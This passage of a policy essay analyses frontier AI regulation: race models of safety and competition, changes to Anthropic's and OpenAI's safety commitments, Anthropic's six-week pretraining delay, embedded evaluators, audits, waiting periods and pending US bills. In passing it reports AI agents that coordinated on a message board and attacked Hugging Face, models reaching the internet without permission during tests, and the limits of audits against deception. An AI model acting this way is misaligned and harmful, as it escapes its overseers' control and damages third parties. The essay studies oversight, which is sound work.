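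In the full model, the rule backfires this way only when the minimum is at or below the safety level the market would have produced. This can happen when the rule covers the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it covers the generalist alone. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will backfire in every version of their game with quadratic costs like those above, as long as the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. The proof fails if work on performance raises the cost of safety work too much.

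The remedy is to set strong enough standards for both companies. In the last row of the table, safety rises and both companies earn more than they would without any rule. Each wanted the other to do more but couldn't rely on it, and the rule guarantees that the other will contribute. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device.

The model is a good argument against regulating only the hospitals and banks that use AI, but a poor one against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because they apply to the developers of frontier models, who correspond to the generalist. The European law covers those developers as well as some businesses that use AI. The model also assumes a measurable level of safety and strict penalties for falling short, and disclosure laws have neither. It does not cover internal deployment, where there is no specialist to shift the work to.

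Disclosure laws could still do harm in ways the model leaves out, by reassuring the public too much or encouraging companies to promise less. Zhu's figures don't show companies promising less, but they cover less than a year of SB 53.

### How to tell a changed launch from changed paperwork

A company could meet nearly every requirement in SB 53 and still launch the same model on the same day as it would have without the law. So counting published frameworks and incident reports won't show whether the law affects deployment. Better evidence would be a launch that a company planned and then delayed or restricted for legal reasons.

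Lawsuits can uncover evidence of whether the law changed a company's decision, because courts can compel companies to produce internal emails and minutes. Suppose OpenAI's records showed that executives had approved a launch, learned from their lawyers that it might break an injunction, and postponed it without any new test results. The law would clearly have caused the delay. If the model had also failed a safety test before the lawyers' warning, the company might have delayed the launch anyway.

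From 2028, the Illinois audits will offer another chance to test whether laws change what companies deploy. An auditor can change a decision by telling executives something new, but that would be an effect of information more than of legal force. Cases where the company already knew about a fault and had decided to accept it will be more revealing. If companies start to fix these faults shortly before an audit, the legal duty is probably influencing their decisions.

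Companies already launch some products later in Europe than in the United States, so the effect of European law can be studied by comparing the two releases, which is mostly not possible with American state laws. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model that could process images from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. That dispute was largely about personal data, so it is weak evidence about how companies handle dangerous abilities. But the same comparison could be made for a frontier model now that the Commission can impose fines. If the model reached Europe three months late with stronger safeguards against misuse, the law would have changed what the company deployed, whereas a delay with no changes to the model would probably mean the company had spent the time on paperwork.

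## Whether caution survives competition between companies

A company that delays an AI model gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, whether the delay was due to a lawsuit, public criticism or its own doubts. If the rivals use that time, the company may feel it can't be as cautious again. A simple mathematical model predicts when this will happen.

### A race in which safety costs speed

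*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

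Each team most wants to build a safe AI itself and least wants a disaster. How much it minds losing depends on the rivalry between the teams, *R*. When *R* is 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. When *R* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, even their own. Let *N* be the number of teams, *a* the safety level they choose and *M* the range over which skill can vary. (These symbols differ from the original ones, which would clash with earlier formulas.) A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*M*, and winning rather than losing is worth *a* × *R* to it. But it would have won one race in *N* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *d*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

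*a* = *M* / (*R* × *N*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, yet it gains just as much from cutting a corner.

If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, *L*. The second-place team could overtake by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by *L*, and it would benefit from doing so unless the leader keeps its own safety level to *L*/*R* or less, where *R* is the rivalry between teams. With a rivalry of 1, a leader that is 0.2 points ahead must limit its safety level to 20% to avoid being overtaken.

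The table applies these formulas, and a similar one for teams that know only their own skill, to a race in which skill varies by up to two points.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, rivalry 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, rivalry 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, rivalry 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
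| Five teams, rivalry 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The chance of disaster is higher in every row when teams know more, but adding teams can occasionally lower it. If skill varies by up to five points, rivalry is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3% to 1.3%. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

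The model behind these results assumes that safety always slows teams down and never attracts customers or recruits. In the model, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and only its precautions matter. Teams choose once, can't make binding agreements and face no regulator. Because they also know exactly how dangerous their choices are, the model shows that a race can end badly even if nobody misjudges the risk.

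In November 2026, OpenAI decided to publish figures on its base models' progress, which some saw as a gesture of trust. In the model, knowing how close a rival is makes a team less careful, so publishing such figures could make OpenAI's rivals less careful. But openness may also reduce rivalry. If five teams went from no knowledge of each other's progress and a rivalry of 1 to full knowledge and a rivalry of 0.5, the risk would fall from 60% to 45%.

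### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, checked that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause.

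If OpenAI always stays more careful than the rival it is responding to, the clause can't by itself make two companies keep undercutting each other. But it lets the least careful company influence everybody else's standards. Suppose one developer drops its safeguards from 100 to 60 on some scale. OpenAI could then go down to 61 and still be more protective than that developer. It could also argue that it added little to the total risk, because that developer's dangerous system was already on the market.

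OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. According to GovAI, the policy also stopped requiring security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model, and now only recommends it for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

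Anthropic gave competition as the main reason. It wrote in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. In comments to TIME that Semafor quotes, an executive also argued against making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards might have been impossible for any company to achieve alone. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could have forced an expensive pause.

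Anthropic's old promise to pause was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version also allowed this if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They worried at first about losing the promise, but decided that dropping it openly was better than keeping it and not following it.

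Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure, though no rival had yet taken advantage of the promise.

An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

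| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every close rival has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
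| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The appendix doesn't list the last situation, in which a rival is just behind. This is the most dangerous case in the race model because the temptation to cut corners is strongest, whereas a team with a long lead can be careful without being overtaken. Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this situation may also be the usual one.

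### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months later, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, although its policy apparently didn't require the delay. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

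*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. Nolan reports that more than 100 employees were also to join the dozens whom the company had already moved to safety and security work. Two other delays affected models that already existed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of another model.

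Anthropic's decision to delay model training is the best evidence so far that a leading company can choose caution despite competition. But competition had already eased a little, because OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A company loses less by waiting if its main rival has recently waited too.

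Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so shameless that somebody inside would expose it. That is a reasonable argument against outright fraud, but a real pause could still have come at a time when it disrupted little.

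### One morning on the stock market

Anthropic's shares, newly listed on the Nasdaq, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that investors force companies to hurry, since investors in this case didn't rush to sell when the company publicly slowed down.

The price rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. The same essay called for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and that alone could have raised the price. Nolan mentions another possible cause. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find new ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and some experts dismissed them, but investors who believed them might have bought shares because they thought the company's product was more powerful.

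The share price was also volatile. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters figures that put the early rise at about 8%, to $98.85, which implies a price of about $91.50 before the essay. The shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, so they had already risen at least 10% from their low without any news of a delay. They had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how much they normally move in a day.

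To isolate the effect of the delay, an economist would subtract the movement of similar shares that morning and compare the remainder with ordinary daily swings. Even then, one case would be weak evidence about other companies, or about how investors would react to a six-month delay. Share prices also don't measure safety. Investors could have approved of the six-week delay because they thought it would cost almost nothing, which is the same reason critics thought it was too small.

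Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that earlier pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down had unsettled some startups that rely on their models.

### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

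The estimate comes from the group's mathematical model of AI development. The model tracks "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and forecasts when AI will take over first programming and then AI research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they prefer to set the date for programming by looking at how much AI already speeds up a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and work out how quickly the result doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, which means the programmers are five times as fast.

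A pretraining delay gains little time in this model because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the training run starts later but benefits from better methods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why even a compulsory wait before using each new model for research would gain months rather than years.

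The exact number isn't very reliable. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied partly on an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but the estimators wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's forecast dates for AI that can replace all human AI researchers had moved about a year earlier in three months. But the reason for the small gain doesn't depend on these forecasts. Delaying one stage of the work usually delays the result by a shorter time.

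Anthropic also delayed mainly to improve its security rather than to gain time. Six weeks could be far more valuable than it sounds if security improves enough to stop a thief from copying the next model, but even a much longer delay would only have postponed the start if security barely improved.

Mowshowitz objects that even the best current practices are inadequate, and better security and alignment for one model don't resolve that objection. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but expects them to fall far short for superintelligence. If he is right, a company that meets its own higher standard in January will still be racing to build something it can't control. He also grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders can't always see when circumstances left it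 no choice.

### Where the pressure goes instead

Public criticism and most safety laws have the most influence over models that customers can see. A company can respond by releasing fewer of its models and using more of them itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments.

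The researchers were more divided on the narrower question of whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models to themselves, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances. The most common reason for expecting companies to withhold them, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned the shortage of computing power. One thought $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million, which would make selling access to the models a poor use of scarce chips. As a reason to expect a release, ten pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

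These are guesses by the 25 people who accepted, out of 182 invited. Still, their reasons suggest how outside pressure could backfire. If criticism or liability makes releases less profitable, internal use becomes more attractive by comparison. For example, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers but didn't by itself stop the company from using it. Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model, which shows that a company can restrict internal use as well as release. But outsiders can check such a restriction only if the company gives them access.

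Caution in one country can also shift the lead to another. According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, four to eight six-week delays would use up that lead. Lifland wants an international agreement because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. But later American releases may also slow Chinese developers, because developers that are behind often learn from the leader's products, for instance by training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers (distillation). One interviewed researcher expected companies to withhold their best models partly to prevent this.

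Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what caution can achieve. If a careful company refuses to help with an attack, the attacker can download a model and remove its safeguards. The refusal still protects people while downloadable models are less capable, and defenders can use those months to fix their software. But it won't prevent the misuse permanently unless the developers of open-weight models are cautious too.

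### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

In the race model, teams would be safer if they could agree to slow down together. But competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back products. If Anthropic and OpenAI jointly postponed their next models by three months, their customers would have less choice and might pay more.

Good intentions are a weak defence for companies that agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped members of an engineers' society from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court wouldn't accept that competition itself was the problem. Authorities have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also use technical discussions to lower their standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing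 with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

A company can announce its own delay, as Anthropic did, because a decision it makes alone isn't an agreement. But the offer most likely to stop a race is "we will wait if you do", which comes close to what antitrust law prohibits. Amodei therefore asked the US government in September for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. The government would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them.

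Europe has no equivalent waiver. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal and risk a fine if they are wrong. The EU's only informal protection for standards that competitors set together is for sustainability standards. An American waiver might therefore not protect companies that also sell their models in Europe.

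Permission to talk wouldn't guarantee a deal either. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expresses doubt that all the frontier developers will easily agree on how to slow down. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Amodei preferred to stop companies from training or deploying more capable models until their safeguards had caught up.

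### Whether rivals match a costly delay

Within a day of Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He also accepted that shifting attention to safety would involve trade-offs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But giving evaluators access is one of Anthropic's less demanding steps, and it doesn't stop a company from launching on schedule.

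A delay is a better test. If OpenAI or Google postponed a large training run in early 2027 without having had an accident, and cited Anthropic's higher standard as the reason, that would be strong evidence for a race to the top. If they instead used Anthropic's six-week delay to overtake it, the race model predicts that Anthropic would lower its standards as its lead disappeared. Amodei has said that the delay could last beyond January if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory, so an extension after a rival's successful launch would count against that prediction.

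The companies' own rules may also provide evidence. OpenAI promised in 2025 to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made because of a rival, although it has since begun rewriting that framework. As of July 2026, an appendix to Anthropic's policy still committed the company to trying to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost was similar. Researchers could also compare how long each company tests its models when a rival has just launched something better and when none has. If testing gets shorter only after such launches, competition is probably weakening caution, even if the written policies stay the same.

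## What policy would suit companies that predictably misjudge risk

Penalties do little to stop a company that is sure nothing will go wrong. In the first section's invented example, a company gains $1 billion from a launch that could cause $500 billion in harm. It believes the probability of that harm is 0.1%, when it is really 1%. It will therefore wait only if it expects to owe more than $1,000 billion if the harm occurs, since 0.1% of $1,000 billion is the $1 billion it would give up by waiting. That is twice the harm itself, and hardly any company could pay it.

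Damages, insurance and bonds still matter, because a company that bears only 2% of the harm would launch even with an accurate estimate of the risk. But when that estimate is wrong, policy also has to correct it or give someone else a say in the decision. These errors are predictable enough to plan for. Founders tend to be overconfident, staff get used to warning signs, and companies overestimate the plan that looks best.

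The table lists seven instruments, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Instrument | Error it addresses | Main cost | Chief failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded forecasts and published risk assessments | Overconfidence that nobody has measured | Staff time | Companies write what looks best |
| Protected channels for staff warnings | Knowledge that doesn't reach or convince the people in charge | Time spent on false alarms | The warning goes back to the same executives |
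| Evaluators with employee-like access | Blind spots inside the company | Salaries and the risk of leaks | Evaluators come to depend on the company |
| Staged release with conditions for withdrawal | Faults that tests missed | Some customers have to wait | A small trial rarely reveals a rare disaster |
| Waiting periods | Haste | Later benefits | Nobody uses the time |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of safety | Delays to safe models | Proof turns into paperwork |
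| Public power to block | Any error that officials notice | Wrongful blocks | Officials misjudge the risk or play favourites |

### Forecasts, risk reports and warnings from staff

If a company records its forecasts, outsiders can use its past errors to correct the next one. Suppose a developer lists 50 possible small failures, such as a model getting past a filter, and gives each a 4% chance. If those estimates are right, about two should happen. If ten happen, the developer has underestimated the risk by a factor of five, and a regulator could multiply its estimate for the next launch by five. In the invented example, this would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. A fully liable company that believed the corrected estimate would then wait, because its threshold for waiting is 0.2%.

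A company could improve its score by adding forecasts of things it understands well, so outsiders should choose some of the questions. The correction also assumes that a company misjudges the risk of catastrophes about as badly as the risk of small failures, and nobody can check that assumption.

Companies must publish risk assessments often enough that each one precedes the decisions it covers. The legislative framework that Anthropic released in June 2026 would require a report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI launched four models between early September and mid-November, so a company reporting every six months could have launched all four between two reports. Amodei has since called for an assessment every time a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, Stanton (2026) reports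 in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That timing suits the known dangers better, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reached top executives but, by their account, changed nothing. A better channel would also send the warning to someone outside the chain of command, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator, and require the company to answer in writing within a few days. The answer would later show whether the executives had disputed the risk or accepted it.

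Anthropic's framework includes whistleblower protection. A September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and signed by groups including Consumer Reports, mentions such protection only among several other measures that deserve attention. That probably undervalues it, given how early OpenAI's staff noticed the missing safeguard.

### Evaluators inside the company

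Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

An evaluator who tests only the finished model sees little of how the company reached its decision. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine training processes, computing power allocation and governance records, and to interview staff. They also want audits to cover the whole company rather than one model at a time, because a model can do harm even if it never reaches a customer.

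The company doesn't have to trust the evaluator completely for this to work. In the invented example, the evaluator correctly puts the risk at 1% and the company puts it at 0.1%. A fully liable company will wait if it gives the evaluator's estimate more than one-ninth of the weight. But an accurate belief won't stop a company that bears little of the harm, so evaluators complement liability, or some power to stop a launch, but are a poor replacement for either.

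### Who checks the evaluators

Karpf warned that evaluators could end up serving the company they inspect. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out how a government should pay private regulators so that they stay alert. The government sets safety goals, and AI companies hire private regulators to show that they have met those goals. Companies and regulators in the model gradually adopt whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests a similar market as one way to organise testing.

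Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators a bounty for each company they catch can easily backfire, because companies learn to behave well under a strict regulator and badly under a lax one. The strict regulator then catches nobody, so it earns no bounties. They recommend instead paying every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found.

In an invented example, strict checking costs an evaluator an extra $3 million. A company behaves well under a strict evaluator but cuts corners under a lax one, which notices one time in five.

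| How the government pays | Strict evaluator earns | Lax evaluator earns |
|---|---|---|
| $10m for catching unsafe behaviour | –$3m | $2m |
| $10m, unless the evaluator missed something; every miss comes to light | $7m | $2m |
| The same, but only a quarter of misses come to light | $7m | $8m |

Under the recommended rule, evaluators benefit from being strict only if more than three in eight misses are discovered. For rare catastrophes, a miss may stay hidden until the disaster happens. A supervisor could address this by planting faults in a test model and counting how many each evaluator finds.

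Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could do this work and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. They would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a developer, which partly answers Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope developers will hire them.

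How evaluators are paid remains a problem. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Washington that would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent a company from buying a good result outright, but an evaluator who wants the same contract next year would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's June framework had a better answer, a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers.

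Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first is the best anyone does today, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company, and it isn't yet feasible. So auditors are currently better equipped to correct a company's honest mistakes than to uncover deliberate lies. The paper's more than 40 authors include Ball, Weil, Trout and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about liability, though not every author endorses every claim.

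Evaluators must also decide whether to publish their tests. A developer that learns what a benchmark (a standard test) rewards can raise its score without serving its customers better. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated this choice with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the institutions' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules did in others. In the simulation, keeping the tests private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few.

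This gives evaluators some reason to keep their tests secret. It doesn't help a government choose between audits, fines and waiting periods, because Dave and colleagues varied only the secrecy of the tests. Simulated institutions are weak evidence in any case. A language model playing a regulator has no career to protect, and Dave and colleagues cite research showing that simulated actors vary less than real ones. They also built in a mismatch between what the benchmarks measured and what customers needed, so the gap partly reflects their assumptions. They treat the results as hypotheses to test elsewhere.

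### Staged releases and waiting periods

In a staged release, a company offers a model to a few customers first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The conditions for withdrawing the model should be in writing before the first stage begins. Otherwise each new fault may come to seem normal, as the damaged seals did at NASA.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A permit to release a model could work the same way. It might expire if the company changed the safeguards, or if the model reached the internet without permission during a test.

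Staging works poorly against rare faults because small trials catch only the common ones. If a full launch has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk is proportional to the number of users, a trial with a hundredth of the users has about a 0.01% chance of causing it. A trial without a catastrophe therefore provides almost no evidence about that danger. Staging also fails for models that anyone can download.

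A waiting period is a less targeted policy. Amodei has suggested that the law could make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long. If every developer has to wait, each loses less by being careful, so the rule addresses haste as well as false beliefs.

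How long the wait should be depends on how quickly testers find faults. If they find half of a model's remaining serious hidden faults every 30 days, they will have found 28% after 14 days, 75% after 60 and 88% after 90. These figures are invented to illustrate why a two-week wait may end before testers have learned much.

Extra time doesn't help if nobody investigates. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. An overconfident company will treat a compulsory wait as a formality, so the law should give outside testers access to the model during the wait. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, so most of the benefit would have to come from what the testers found.

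### The burden of proof and the power to block

Companies can normally launch a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. A law could reverse this and require the developer to show that the model is safe enough. This would suit companies that misjudge risk, because they could no longer launch a model on their own confidence alone. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the proposed SAFE AI Act, wants developers to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

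Nobody knows what would count as proof that an AI system is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of an earlier bill, concedes that testers still can't say when they have done enough to call a system safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposals for federal law on similar grounds, because they describe in detail how federal law would override state law but give far less detail on the measurements, the thresholds and who would do the assessing.

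Statistics also limit what tests can prove. To show with 95% confidence that something fails less than 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A developer can run that many trials on a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, but can't release a model 3,000 times to measure how often release goes badly. A workable law would therefore require developers to prove that particular safeguards work, and leave the remaining risk to judgement.

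Giving the government power to block releases puts that judgement in the hands of officials. Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to stop or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but only for four specific risks and with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's October draft was much narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Politico report, it would let the government act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

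The word "imminent" would probably exclude the invented example, since officials could hardly call a 1% chance of harm imminent. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Amodei's November proposal is much broader and would let the government, after a defined administrative process, block a launch, a training run or internal use that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public".

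### When the regulator is wrong

Officials misjudge risks too. Amodei acknowledges the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons, Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for stricter rules.

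Cautious regulation also delays benefits. According to Amodei, a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, partly because regulators assume most candidates won't work. If regulators treated AI models the same way, patients could wait years for treatments the models would have helped discover.

A regulator that is right most of the time can still do harm. Suppose that ten of 100 models are as dangerous as the one in the invented example and the other 90 are safe. Launching a safe model gains society $2 billion, and launching a dangerous one costs it an expected $3 billion. Officials judge 80% of each kind correctly, so they flag eight of the dangerous models and 18 of the safe ones. If they block every model they flag, society avoids $24 billion in expected losses but gives up $36 billion in benefits.

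Now suppose the same officials only delay the flagged models by three months for outside testing, which costs society $0.2 billion per model and halves the risk. Delaying the dangerous models saves a net $18.4 billion, and delaying the safe ones costs $3.6 billion. The policy therefore yields a net benefit of $14.8 billion, even though permanently blocking models with the same error rate does harm.

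Established companies may also gain from strict rules, because an audit costs a small developer proportionally more. A $20 million yearly audit would be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but 6% of the yearly AI budget of a developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years. Legislators can limit this disadvantage with thresholds. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It required yearly audits only for those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

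### Weighing a wrongful release against a wrongful delay

A simple rule can take both kinds of mistake into account. Officials should move to a stricter measure when

*p* × *v* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is their estimate of the probability of harm, *v* is the extra share of the harm that the stricter measure would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm, and *c* is the extra benefit that society would lose.

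In the invented example, waiting three months instead of launching immediately costs $0.2 billion and prevents half of a possible $500 billion in harm. The wait is worthwhile if *p*, the probability of that harm, is above 0.08%, because *p* × $250 billion is then more than $0.2 billion. The table continues the calculation for stricter measures, using the first section's figures for limited access.

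| Decision | Benefit society keeps | Share of harm prevented | Best choice if the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch now | $2bn | None | Below 0.08% |
| Full launch after three months of outside testing | $1.8bn | 50% | 0.08% to 0.3% |
| Limited access | $1.2bn | 90% | 0.3% to 2.4% |
| No launch | None | 100% | Above 2.4% |

The company's own estimate of 0.1% is high enough to justify the three-month wait, so officials could require it without first winning an argument about the probability. At the true probability of 1%, limited access would be better still, but the wait would cut society's expected loss from $3 billion to $0.7 billion.

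The answer depends on the value of what people would have to wait for. If the model were needed to develop a vaccine, and a three-month delay cost $2 billion in lives and money, waiting would be better than launching immediately only if the probability were above 0.8%.

Officials can undo a wrongful delay more easily than a wrongful release, which is a reason to delay when they are very unsure. But a temporary order to delay a release can become permanent if nobody has to reconsider it, so each order should expire after a fixed time unless officials give new reasons for it. Officials should also record the probability of harm they estimated, so that others can check their forecasts as well as the company's.

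### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for American legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block them.
3. Embedded evaluators get employee-like access to every frontier developer.
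4. A "speed limit" prevents recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that follows the new rules should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with them.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three overlapping bills. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

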